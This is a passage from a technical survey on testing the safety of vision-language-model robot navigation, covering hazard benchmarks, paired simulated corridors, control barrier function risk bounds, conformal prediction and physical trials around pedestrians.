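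The image-only results do not directly apply to a filter like CORE, because its VLM only has to mark dangerous areas, not judge the proposed movement.

### Safe scenes that look suspicious

The near misses in TouchSafeBench are safe scenes that look like the start of a collision. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on many other kinds of suspicious but safe scenes.

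A text-to-video model generated 1,200 five-second scenarios in homes and factories, as a humanoid robot would see them. The main part of the benchmark has 200 videos in each of four groups: plainly safe scenes, safe scenes that look suspicious, obvious hazards, and hazards that depend on context. A scene with a wet floor sign counts as suspicious but safe if the robot's path clearly avoids the wet area. Many videos belong to sets that share a setting and an action but differ in one visible detail. For instance, the robot chops vegetables while a person's hand either rests beside the cutting board or crosses the path of the blade.

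Ten VLMs judged every half-second of video without seeing what came next. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Misses, obvious / contextual hazards | False alarms, plainly safe / suspicious scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15% / 27% | 18% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% / 29% | 16% / 26% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 26% / 56% | 6% / 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% / 28% | 38% / 56% |
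| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 66% / 90% | 3% / 2% |

Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 0.8B have opposite faults. Gemma raised an alarm in more than half of the suspicious but safe half-seconds, while Qwen hardly ever raised one. Yet their whole-video scores, which weight misses and false alarms equally, are almost the same, at 65.5 and 64.2 per cent. Gemini Robotics-ER raised few false alarms but missed many hazards, as it did on TouchSafeBench.

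Nine of the ten models gave more false alarms on suspicious scenes than on plain ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was ten percentage points, so a test with only plain scenes would have understated how often it gives false alarms. All ten models missed contextual hazards more often than obvious ones, and misleading text in the scene made all of them less reliable. The leading models of late 2026, none of which were tested, may do better.

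Some of the contextual misses may reflect disagreement over the correct answer. Another VLM, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the videos, and two people checked 200 of them. In the videos with contextual hazards, the two people agreed on 71 per cent of the half-second intervals. Where they agreed, the benchmark's label matched theirs only 73 per cent of the time. A miss rate of 27 per cent is therefore hard to interpret.

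The timing results have a similar problem. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave its first alarm within half a second after the hazard began in 53.5 per cent of cases. But when both annotators saw a hazard, they placed its beginning within half a second of each other in only half of the videos. The labels for plainly safe and suspicious scenes are much more reliable, so the false-alarm rates are more trustworthy.

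Panpatil and colleagues also recorded 20 real clips and tested nine of the models on them. The models ranked in much the same order as on the generated videos, with correlations of 0.87 for misses and 0.78 for false alarms. Twenty clips are too few to estimate how often any model would fail in a real building.

### Checking that a safe solution exists

A robot that breaks a rule may have had no way to finish the task without breaking it. *SafeStage*, the benchmark for robot arms that gives credit only for safe completions, therefore checked each of its 97 tasks to make sure that the arm could complete it safely and that some ways of completing it were unsafe. In one task, the arm has to move a coffee can with a bottle standing on it. Moving the can straight away knocks the bottle over, but the arm can move the bottle first.

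With an ordinary instruction, four models completed 34 per cent of the runs on average, and 71 per cent of those completions broke the safety rule. Every task had a safe solution, but a model might lack the skill for it, as it often takes more steps. This may be why an explicit warning about the hazard did not help. With the warning, safe completions fell from 9.8 to 5.9 per cent of runs, mainly because the models completed fewer tasks of any kind.

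A program decides whether each run was safe, using exact positions and contact forces from the simulator. To check the program, people watched videos of 240 runs and gave their own verdicts without seeing the program's. They agreed with 96 per cent of the violations it reported, and the program found 99 per cent of the violations they reported. People can't see a very light touch on video, so this checks whether the program's rules make sense to people more than it checks the program's precision. A navigation test could use the same check for rules such as not driving "close" to a person, a term that CORE's hospital task left vague.

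### The same corridor with and without a wet floor sign

A tester can easily turn the delivery robot's corridor into a pair by building it twice in simulation, with the same start, goal, nurse, cart and lighting. In both versions, the nominal controller proposes the shortest path, which runs close to the left wall. The floor there is dry in one version and wet in the other. The wet version also has a yellow sign beside the path, but the sign doesn't block it, so a robot that only avoids obstacles could drive the same way both times.

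The robot passes the dry version if it reaches the goal, and the wet version if it stays off the wet tiles. There are four possible joint outcomes:

| Dry corridor | Wet corridor with sign | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Stays off the wet tiles | The robot can drive the route, and the change in the scene altered its behaviour |
| Reaches the goal | Drives over the wet tiles | The robot can drive the route but did not respond correctly to the hazard |
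| Does not reach the goal | Stays off the wet tiles | No evidence of caution, because the robot may be stuck, broken or afraid of everything |
| Does not reach the goal | Drives over the wet tiles | A false alarm or breakdown on the dry floor and a miss on the wet one, so its stops do not track the danger |

The tester can't tell from separate pass rates how often the robot passes both versions of a corridor. Suppose the tester builds 20 such corridors, and the robot passes 16 dry versions and 16 wet ones. It might pass both versions of 16 corridors and fail both versions of the other four, probably because of something about those four, such as poor distance estimates. Or it might pass both versions of only 12, with false alarms in four dry corridors and misses in four other wet ones, which suggests two separate faults. In general, if the pass rates are *a* and *b*, the share of pairs in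 which the robot passes both versions lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. If both pass rates are 80 per cent, that share is between 60 and 80 per cent.

The dry lane in the middle of the corridor gives the robot a safe way to the goal, so it serves the same purpose as *SafeStage*'s check. The tester should therefore also record whether the robot reaches the goal in the wet version. CORE doesn't plan detours, so it might stop at the edge of the wet area and pass the test without delivering anything. If the wet area covered the whole width of the corridor, stopping would be the right response.

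A robot that relies on a height map of the floor would probably fall in the second row. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, point out that a water stain has no height, so wet and dry tiles look the same on such a map. They tested a simulated humanoid robot among boxes, bottles, phones and spills. In one setting with five added obstacles, the robot using depth alone reached the goal in 30 per cent of trials, and did so without stepping on any hazard in 23 per cent. With colour images as well, the figures were 41 and 35 per cent.

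The sign in the first row of the table has height, unlike the water, so a robot that keeps far away from every obstacle would avoid the wet tiles even if it did not understand the sign. The tester can check for this with a third version of the corridor, in which the floor is dry and a board of the same size and shape advertises the cafeteria. If the robot also stays away from the cafeteria board, it is reacting to the object rather than its meaning.

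Even in a perfect pair, the scenes are identical apart from the wet-floor sign only until the robot reacts to it. After that, events may differ for reasons unrelated to the wet floor. For example, a nurse who steps out after ten seconds might meet the robot in one scene but not the other. The tester can limit this effect by scoring the part of the route near the sign separately.

Another way is to go back to still images, where nothing diverges. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) does this for self-driving cars, pairing 66 real driving scenes with copies in which software has added one hazard to the view ahead. It scores both the model's written reasoning and its planned path. For the delivery robot, the same method could help explain a result in the second row. If the VLM's answer doesn't change when the sign appears, the VLM failed to detect or interpret it. If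 the answer does change and the robot still drives over the wet tiles, the fault lies in grounding, the filter or the delay.

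## A mathematical bound on the risk of entering an unsafe area

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated that a robot with CORE will stay out of unsafe areas on at least 90 per cent of its trips, if certain assumptions hold. The calculation relies on a control barrier function, which keeps the robot out of areas marked as forbidden on its map, and a theorem that puts an upper limit on the risk from hazards missing from the map.

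### Slowing down as the edge gets closer

Let *h* be the robot's distance in metres from the edge of the nearest forbidden area, with a minus sign if the robot is inside that area. The safe region is every position where *h* is zero or more. In the wet corridor, *h* is 0.4 when the robot is 40 centimetres from the wet area and −0.4 when it is 40 centimetres into it. The control barrier function limits how fast *h* may fall:

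d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

In CORE, *α* is 0.25 per second. Suppose the robot starts 1.4 metres away, heads straight for the edge and always goes as fast as the rule permits. Its distance after *t* seconds is 1.4e^(−0.25*t*):

| Time | Distance to the edge | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.40 m | 0.35 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.52 m | 0.13 m/s |
| 8 s | 0.19 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 12 s | 0.07 m | 0.02 m/s |

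Every four seconds, the robot's distance from the edge shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was, but it never reaches zero, so the robot never crosses the edge.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a region if and only if *h* is not falling when the system is at the edge. A rule that applied only at the edge would let a robot arrive at full speed and then require it to stop instantly. The modern condition applies everywhere in the region, so the robot slows down before it reaches the edge. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot over the edge to *h* = −0.4, the right-hand side is positive, and the robot has to move back towards the safe region at 0.1 metres per second or more.

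### Hazards that are missing from the map

The proof applies only to the region marked as safe on the robot's map. If the VLM misses the wet floor sign and the nearest forbidden area on the map is a wall five metres away, the filter permits 1.25 metres per second. The robot can then drive onto the wet tiles at its top speed without violating the condition.

If the VLM detects the sign a moment later, *h* drops suddenly from several metres to below zero. The filter then steers the robot out, but the robot has already broken the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an update to the map never marks the robot's current position as unsafe. This assumption holds only if the VLM and the grounding step find every hazard before the robot enters it.

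Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this assumption by judging safety from measured clearance alone, so an engineer can replace the vision-language model (VLM) in their system without affecting the guarantee. CORE's rules depend on what a scene means, so its guarantee has to include the VLM's error rate, and replacing the VLM would require recalculating the guarantee.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper starts from three quantities:

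- *m*(*r*), the detection probability, is the chance that one new reading correctly detects an unsafe area at distance *r*.
- *δ*, the allowed risk, is the highest acceptable chance that the robot will enter an unsafe area.
- *γ* is the part of *δ* that the designer reserves for scenes in which detection fails altogether, such as a corridor with a type of sign that the VLM never recognises.

The theorem also needs a measure of how close the robot is to trouble. Ravichandran and colleagues use *c*/(*r* + *ℓ*), where *r* is the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not detected, and *c* and *ℓ* are positive constants. The constant *c* cancels out later, so a simpler version is

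*D* = *ℓ*/(*r* + *ℓ*).

*D* is close to 0 when the nearest undetected hazard is far away and equals 1 when the robot enters it. With the published value of *ℓ* = 0.1, *D* is 0.02 at four metres and 0.5 at ten centimetres. The robot can't calculate *D* because the locations of undetected hazards are unknown. But a designer who knows *m*(*r*) can calculate the expected value of *D*, its average over all possible readings. More readings lower this average because they make a nearby hazard less likely to remain undetected.

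The theorem states that if the robot takes enough readings to keep the expected value of *D* at or below *δ* − *γ*, then

P(the robot ever enters an unsafe area) ≤ *δ*.

The proof relies on Ville's inequality, which *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) had already used for robots subject to random disturbances. It applies to a quantity that is never negative and that, whatever has happened so far, is not expected to rise. The chance that the quantity ever exceeds a level *λ* is at most its expected starting value divided by *λ*. For example, a gambler who brings $10 to a fair game and cannot borrow has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching $100.

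*D* corresponds to the gambler's money. If its expected value starts at *δ* − *γ* and never rises, the chance that *D* ever reaches 1 is at most *δ* − *γ*. Adding *γ* for the scenes in which detection fails bounds the total risk at *δ*.

### Three readings in four metres

Ravichandran and colleagues derive the figure of 90 per cent from the theorem by considering a robot that drives straight at a hazard four metres away at 0.35 metres per second. They assume that each reading takes about three seconds, so the robot has time for three readings before it reaches the hazard after 11.4 seconds.

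The calculation uses a detection probability of 75 per cent, a cautious version of the 85 per cent that the VLM scored on unsafe rules in the image test. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the hazard three times is 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent. Late detections, which leave the robot close to the hazard, bring the expected value of *D* to about 2.6 per cent, well below the allowed 10 per cent.

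The measured delay, however, was 4.4 seconds. With that delay, the robot completes only two readings before it arrives, and the chance of missing the hazard both times is 0.25², or 6.3 per cent. The expected value of *D* rises to about 7 per cent, so the 10 per cent bound still holds, but the risk of missing the hazard is four times as high. The robot would have to slow to 0.3 metres per second to complete a third reading.

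A more serious problem is that the calculation spaces the readings evenly, at 4, 2.7 and 1.3 metres from the hazard, but CORE discards everything less than three metres away. Only the reading at four metres would count, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a miss. The calculation works better for a hazard visible from seven metres, because the robot then has four metres of usable distance before the cutoff. It does not cover a wet floor sign that comes into view around a corner four metres ahead.

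The published calculation also assumes that one detection is enough to close a square on CORE's map, but the map leaves a square open if at least half of its points are safe. If each reading adds the same number of points and a miss marks the floor as safe, two of three readings must detect the hazard, and the chance of failure rises from 1.6 to 15.6 per cent. With only two readings, both must detect it, and the chance of failure is 44 per cent. These figures are probably too high, since CORE prevented 28 of 30 violations in simulation. Closer views may add more points to each square, and the VLM may detect more than 75 per cent of hazards.

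The theorem also implies that the robot will probably never enter an unsafe area, however long it drives. Cosner and colleagues limit their bounds to a fixed number of steps, because a system exposed to unbounded random disturbances will eventually leave any bounded safe region. A robot that keeps meeting new hazards has a similar problem. If it has an independent 1.6 per cent chance of missing each hazard, its chance of entering at least one passes 10 per cent at the seventh. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring that *D* is never expected to rise, but the published calculation covers only one approach to one hazard. The calculation therefore supports a claim about a trip with a few hazards much better than a claim about a month of deliveries.

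### When the VLM misses the same sign every time

The 1.6 per cent figure depends on misses being independent, but the VLM is probably more likely to miss a sign that it has already missed once. In the extreme case, it misses the same 25 per cent of signs on every reading, so extra readings do not help and the risk stays at 25 per cent.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The next table assumes that the VLM never recognises a certain share of hazards and misses the others independently, with an average detection rate of 75 per cent across all hazards:

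| Hazards that the VLM never recognises | Risk after three readings | Risk after two readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

If the VLM never recognises one hazard in ten, the 10 per cent bound fails even with three readings.

The theorem can allow for such hazards through *γ*, but the paper is inconsistent about its value. The main text reserves a third of the allowed risk for them, which would be 3.3 per cent. The appendix, which contains the calculation, sets *γ* to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge there that this assumption is "not conservative" and that a fully cautious version would guarantee safety on only 75 per cent of trips.

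Reserving 3.3 per cent would still fit the 90 per cent claim, because the total risk with two readings would be 6.3 plus 3.3, or 9.6 per cent. But nobody has shown that the VLM fails altogether in no more than 3.3 per cent of scenes. The image test measured an average over 100 images, and the same average could come from occasional misses everywhere or constant misses in a few places. To distinguish these cases, a tester could record the approach to each of several hundred different hazards, run the VLM on several images from each approach, and count the hazards it misses every time.

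A faster VLM makes the independence assumption even less believable. Chen and Chandra's model answers in 0.158 seconds, so a robot moving at CORE's speed could take 72 readings in four metres. If each reading had an independent 25 per cent chance of missing the hazard, the chance of all 72 missing it would be about 1 in 10⁴³. That figure is not credible, because successive images would be only about five centimetres apart and look almost identical.

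### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can work without assuming that readings are independent. The tester collects examples with known answers, measures the model's error on each, and chooses a safety margin large enough to cover most of the errors.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots that use large pre-trained models to detect obstacles. Each example is an entire environment, such as a furnished room, and its score is the model's worst error from any position the robot might occupy. If the model misjudges the edge of a table in ten successive images, the room still gets only one score, so it doesn't matter whether errors within a room are related.

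*Perceive With Confidence* uses 400 environments to set the margin, with a target of 85 per cent. In the basic form of the method, the tester sorts the 400 scores and uses the 341st smallest as the margin, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If a new environment comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the margin has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or 85 per cent, of covering it. In 30 physical room layouts, the robot was safe 90 per cent of the time.

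This guarantee assumes that the calibration environments are independent samples from the same source as the places where the robot will work, so a margin calibrated on living rooms provides little evidence of safety in a hospital. It also assumes that obstacles stay still, so it does not cover moving people, such as nurses.

Dixit and colleagues' method deals with obstacles, but a tester could try applying the same reasoning to wet floors. If the VLM never mentions the sign in a corridor, no margin around the other objects is sure to cover the wet tiles, so the score for that corridor is effectively infinite. If this happened in 60 or more of the 400 environments, the 341st score would be infinite and the method would give no usable margin, though the tester would learn that the VLM was not good enough for an 85 per cent guarantee. An average detection rate can hide the same weakness in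 CORE's calculation.

The scope of a conformal guarantee depends on what counts as one example. Dong, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, build the margin into a control barrier function, but their guarantee covers each sensed obstacle separately. If each margin has a 95 per cent chance of being large enough and the robot passes ten obstacles, the chance that all ten are large enough could be as low as 50 per cent. They have tested the system only in simulation.

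*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) predicts where each pedestrian will walk and puts a margin around the prediction. The robot widens the margins after poor predictions and narrows them after good ones, so the method doesn't require people to behave as they did in earlier data. The robot checks each planned movement against these margins and brakes if it can't verify that any movement is safe.

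The bound limits the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone. This share is at most a chosen target, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, plus the share of steps in which the robot has lost track of a pedestrian or has no verified movement available. The guarantee therefore weakens as the robot misses people more often. The bound does not account for errors in the measured positions of detected people.

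A limit on the average is also a weaker guarantee than CORE's. With a 5 per cent target, a robot could spend three minutes of every hour too close to people and still satisfy the bound.

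## Trials with physical robots around people

When a robot comes down the corridor, a real nurse may hesitate, step aside or stop to watch. A simulation includes such reactions only if its designers thought of them. A physical trial also involves real delays and the sensor noise that probably caused CORE's extra grounding errors on Spot.

Physical trials are slow and expensive, so researchers run few of them. Pham and colleagues could test each agent on 1,839 simulated routes, while most of the physical studies below ran a few dozen trials per system or fewer. Conditions also change from one trial to the next as the light fades or the battery runs down. And testers cannot use volunteers to stage the most dangerous situations, such as a child running out in front of a robot that may not stop.

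### How testers score a robot among people

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023; published in a journal in 2025) gives the most detailed guidance. It distinguishes trials partly by how much the tester controls the people. In a field study, the robot meets people who are not part of the experiment, for example in a mall. In a deployment, the robot works in a building whose occupants know about it. In a laboratory experiment, participants follow instructions, often to recreate a standard encounter such as a robot and a person approaching head-on. In a staged interaction, participants have a role or an activity but move fairly freely.

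Field studies can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but their encounters cannot be repeated exactly. Laboratory encounters are easier to repeat, but the instructions given to participants change how they behave.

The recommended measures include the number of collisions with people, the smallest distance to a person, and the share of the route that passes within a set distance of someone, such as half a metre. They also include the time to collision, which is how long the robot and a person would take to meet if both kept their current speed and direction. If the delivery robot and a nurse are four metres apart and each moves towards the other at one metre per second, the time to collision is two seconds. If the nurse is walking away and the robot follows at the same speed, they never meet, although the distance is still four metres.

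None of these measures records whether the nurse felt safe. Francis and colleagues consider well-run surveys arguably the best way to find out, but surveys are expensive, and small ones often give results that other researchers cannot reproduce. Answers also depend on who takes part. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that people unfamiliar with robots tolerated fewer errors than roboticists did. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports that a positive bias is likely because its participants were volunteers and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots.

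People's familiarity with a robot can also affect how often it collides with them. Some researchers whom Francis and colleagues consulted had seen robots collide with visitors after performing well around the development team. They concluded that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way. A trial in which laboratory staff act as pedestrians could therefore make a robot look safer than it is.

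If a robot in a trial has no separate safety layer, the guidelines call for a person ready to stop it, or for testing in simulation instead.

### Giving a person more room than a trash can

In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the navigation model OmniVLA responds differently to people and objects. OmniVLA is a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters that turns a camera image and a goal into a short path. The researchers used software to replace pedestrians in recorded images with objects, such as trash cans, in the same places.

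OmniVLA's paths did not differ systematically between people and objects. The model mostly gave more room to whatever stood out from the background. When the software increased a pedestrian's contrast, OmniVLA made a wider detour around the same person in the same place. A nurse in white against a white wall might therefore get less room than one in dark blue.

A simple classifier that read OmniVLA's internal values could distinguish people from objects, and another could detect approaching danger with about 74 per cent accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that the model wasn't using this information to choose its path, and developed a two-stage training method, SALSA, to make it do so.

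The first stage uses pairs of images that differ only in whether they show a person or an object. It penalises the model unless its path leaves at least 15 centimetres more room for the person than for the object. The second stage looks about one second ahead in each recording. If the robot is about to come within 30 centimetres of something, the model learns to slow down and steer away, and below 15 centimetres it learns to stop.

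The study's larger test is offline and uses 4,902 frames from 13 recordings of robots that people steered along sidewalks. The study has no closed-loop simulation. A frame counts as a near-collision if the model's proposed path comes within 60 centimetres of anything the laser scanner detected. The person–object test appears to measure how often the path leaves more room for a person than for an object in the same place. The study measures progress relative to the human driver's.

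| Model | Near-collisions | Person–object test | Progress toward the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 2,460 | 52.8% | 108.9% |
| OmniVLA after the first stage | 2,580 | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| OmniVLA after both stages (SALSA) | 334 | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| NoMaD, an earlier model | 511 | 44% | 0.4% |

SALSA reduced near-collisions by 86 per cent. NoMaD also had few near-collisions, but only because it hardly moved. The first training stage taught the model to distinguish people from objects but slightly increased near-collisions, so this ability alone did not make the robot safer.

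Although SALSA scored 93 per cent on the person–object test, on average it left people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects, a difference that a pedestrian would probably not notice. The training aimed for 15 centimetres.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then compared SALSA with the original OmniVLA on a four-legged robot with a single camera:

| Scenario | Trials with SALSA | Reached the goal, SALSA / OmniVLA | Collided, SALSA / OmniVLA |
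|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacle | 5 | 80% / 60% | 0% / 40% |
| Narrow passage | 18 | 100% / 15% | 0% / 31% |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 100% / 20% | 0% / 20% |
| Dynamic obstacle | 8 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 25% |
| Several obstacles in sequence | 2 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

SALSA had no collisions in 38 trials, but only five of those were in the pedestrian scenario. OmniVLA collided in one of its five pedestrian trials. In the encounter the study describes, a person walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it. OmniVLA kept going until it was close to the person and then swerved, while SALSA turned earlier and took a wider path. The study doesn't report how many people took part, what instructions they received or whether an operator could stop the robot.

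The table covers only trials with complete logs. In the narrow passage, this left 18 trials for SALSA and 13 for OmniVLA. If bad trials were more likely to have incomplete logs, the results for either model could be too favourable.

The study also credits SALSA with increasing real-world clearance from pedestrians by 76 per cent. This figure matches the offline test's 75.9 per cent increase in clearance from obstacles of every kind. The results for the physical robot do not include its distance from the pedestrian.

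### A humanoid that reaches the goal and hits things on the way

*MEMVLN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions separately from success for a G1 humanoid robot. The robot followed written instructions, such as walking past some sofas to the handwriting on a wall and stopping at the door on the right. The study doesn't describe any people on the routes, so its collision results are evidence of how well the robot avoids contact in general.

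The robot's VLM has 4 billion parameters and chooses the next movement from recent camera images. MemVLN adds a memory of earlier views, which helps with long instructions, and a second model that supplies information about the shape of the scene. The researchers recorded 30 routes in one physical scene, with a person correcting the robot's mistakes. They used 24 for extra training and kept six for testing. Four versions of the system each attempted the six test instructions five times, for 120 trials in all.

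| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 5 of 30 (17%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| VLM with memory | 9 of 30 (30%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Full MemVLN | 12 of 30 (40%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Full MemVLN with extra training | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

A trial counts as a collision if the robot touches something, even if the contact doesn't block it or end the trial. With memory alone, the robot reached its goal more often but also had more collisions. The extra training led to two more successes and didn't change the number of collisions.

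Although that total did not change, results on individual routes changed greatly. On the route that ends at a bucket next to a lamp, the extra training reduced collisions from three in five trials to none. On another, which passes an armchair and a fire extinguisher to reach a glass door, it increased them from one to four. No version completed the route to the second door on the right after a row of windows.

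Some trials counted as both successes and collisions. On the route to a sink, the version with extra training reached the goal in four of five trials and collided in three, so it must have done both in at least two. The same calculation across all six routes gives at least four such trials. At most ten of the 30 trials (33 per cent) therefore ended at the goal without a collision, compared with the reported success rate of 47 per cent.

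The humanoid sent images to a workstation and received commands from it over Wi-Fi. In a separate speed test, the full model took 0.69 seconds on average to choose a movement, and the wireless transfer adds to this delay. The physical trials included the effect of every such delay on the robot's movement, so the tester didn't have to estimate it.

### Four scenes with actors

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, staged encounters in which a robot could avoid touching anyone and still behave badly. Like the sidewalk robot of Peng, He and colleagues, their Spot robot has a VLM choose among paths drawn on the camera image, in this case the one that disturbs people least. The participants stood at set positions or walked in set directions:

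- One person stands on a ladder and wipes a glass wall.
- Two people talk as they walk, while a third walks alone.
- Two people take photographs near someone who is using a phone.
- Several people queue at a vending machine.

In each scene, the researchers marked a zone that the robot should stay out of. This was a 1.8-metre square around the ladder and, in the other scenes, the space between the people who were together. They measured how long the robot spent in the zone, how long it was within 25 centimetres of anyone, and how long it faced someone nearby. They ran their own system and five others three times in each scene, for a total of 72 trials.

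The paper's own system never entered a zone. In the ladder scene, it took 28 seconds to reach the goal, while ViNT, a general navigation model, spent 12 seconds inside the zone. Another system drove into the ladder. Researchers who stage hazards with real people have to be prepared for such collisions, but the paper does not report whether an operator could stop the robot.

A robot can also score zero for time in the zone because it got stuck. In the trials with people who talked as they walked, two of the other systems stayed out of the zone but did not reach the goal within the 90-second limit. One of them, VLM-Social-Nav, stopped in front of a pedestrian and turned on the spot. It spent an average of five seconds within 25 centimetres of someone.

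The 25-centimetre limit for personal space is lenient, since Francis and colleagues put the edge of even intimate space at 45 centimetres. A robot that passed everyone at 30 centimetres would record no violations, though many people would probably object.

Fang and colleagues designed the experiment to rely less on surveys after each trial, but they also ran a separate study in which 54 people chose the best path on photographs. For most photographs, the VLM's two most frequent choices matched the most common human ones. This supports using a VLM to choose the path, but the respondents were judging photographs, with no robot passing them.

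### The operator on the street

In *WayTrace*, Patel, Frey and colleagues (2026) sent a robot with legs and wheels on four missions in Zurich, where its encounters with people were natural. The robot travelled through crowded pedestrian streets, past restaurant tables and construction sites, and along rural trails. One VLM reads directions from a web map and gives instructions such as "cross the road to the left", and a second draws the path on the camera image. A new instruction takes about three seconds to affect the robot's path, so a much faster controller avoids obstacles and pedestrians in the meantime.

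The missions covered about 2.4 kilometres. The study reports no operator interventions on the three city missions and two on the longest mission. Both times, the operator gave the robot a different instruction because it would otherwise have kept turning after completing a turn.

The operator also paused the robot at a tram crossing to check whether a tram was coming, because the system cannot react to trams. Patel and colleagues did not count this as an intervention because the instructions and the path stayed the same. On the same mission, the robot stepped onto the road beside a crosswalk and joined the crosswalk partway across. The mission still counts as 100 per cent autonomous. The pause may be the most important event for safety, since a robot that crosses tram tracks without checking could cause a serious accident.

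Other studies define failure differently. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) counts a trial as failed if the safety operator has to press the emergency stop or take control. The researchers repeat a trial only if they confirm from the logs that it had a mechanical or equipment fault unrelated to navigation. Under these rules, their system succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 53 and 49 per cent for two other systems.

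In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), an operator took over whenever a sidewalk robot got too close to obstacles or pedestrians or drifted off the walkable area. The trials covered 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. The study reports how often the operator intervened, because a collision rate is a poor measure of the robot's safety when an operator is preventing collisions.

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) used partly staged encounters in which a pedestrian crossed the robot's path twice on every route. The new system, MIMIC, avoided the pedestrian 76 per cent of the time, compared with 18 and 29 per cent for two versions of an older system. On the 400-metre route, an operator intervened four times with MIMIC, and 19 and 11 times with the older versions.

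Intervention counts depend on the operator as well as the robot. A robot moving at 1.1 metres per second travels more than a metre in the second an operator takes to react, so the operator has to act before knowing whether the robot will stop by itself. Cautious operators will interrupt some trials that would have ended safely, and less cautious ones will allow some very close passes. An operator who knows which system is running may also wait longer before stopping the new one. Publishing the robot's speed and its distance from the person at each intervention would make the counts easier to compare.

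Trials in public places can also include unplanned events. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a 109-metre run through a shopping mall in which a pedestrian suddenly came around a blind corner and the robot turned away in time. The study presents this run as a demonstration, so it can't be used to estimate how often the robot would fail.

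### Sensors, researchers and the people passed

In a few studies, the people who met the robot judged it themselves. *Look Further* (2026) tested whether a delivery robot for residential buildings would make a better impression if it detected people from farther away. The 42 participants rated its safety, smoothness and politeness on seven-point scales. The longer detection range made a better impression when the robot and the participant approached each other head-on. At a blind corner, only the safety ratings differed significantly, and many participants said they had barely noticed a difference between the robot's behaviours.

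The researchers excluded one participant who was clearly provocative toward the robot. This makes sense in a study of ordinary impressions, but a robot in a real building will also meet people like this.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a smart wheelchair in *Learning to Tune Like an Expert*. A VLM describes how crowded and difficult the scene is, and a smaller model uses the description to adjust settings such as the top speed. Riders and pedestrians both rated this system higher for perceived safety than the alternatives. Asking both groups is sensible because a sudden stop might reassure a pedestrian but alarm the rider.

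Ratings from onlookers are easier to collect, but they may not match those of people near the robot. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) sent questionnaires about laboratory trials to 70 people. In *Point of View* (2026), participants rated identical robot paths from above, from close by and from farther away, and their ratings of how sociable and disturbing the robot was differed significantly between views.

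The studies differ in who or what decided whether the robot was safe:

| Study | People the robot met | Basis for judging safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Act on What You See* | A pedestrian who stopped in front of it | Robot logs, and a laser scanner in the offline test |
| *MEMVLN* | None described | Contact with anything |
| Fang and colleagues | Participants with set positions or directions | Zones and distances chosen by the researchers |
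| Patel and colleagues | Ordinary pedestrians | The operator's decision to intervene |
| *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot* | A pedestrian who crossed twice per route | Avoidance of the pedestrian, and the operator's decision to intervene |
| *Look Further* | Study participants | The participants' own ratings |

These methods can give different results for the same event. Suppose the delivery robot passes 40 centimetres behind a nurse who is working at a cart. A test with a half-metre limit would record a violation, but one with Fang and colleagues' 25-centimetre limit would not. An operator might see no reason to intervene. The nurse, who never noticed the robot, might give it the highest safety rating, but could have been hurt by stepping back at the wrong moment.

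## What a given number of trials can show

Whichever standard a tester uses to judge a robot passing close to a person, each trial counts as a success or a failure, and the totals depend partly on luck. In simulation, CORE prevented the violation in 28 of 30 unsafe trials. With new random starting positions, the same robot in the same buildings might have prevented it in 26, or in all 30.

### The range behind 28 out of 30

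A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the observed result. Testers usually choose a 95 per cent interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For small numbers of trials, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which Pham and colleagues use for VLN-SAFE. Its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

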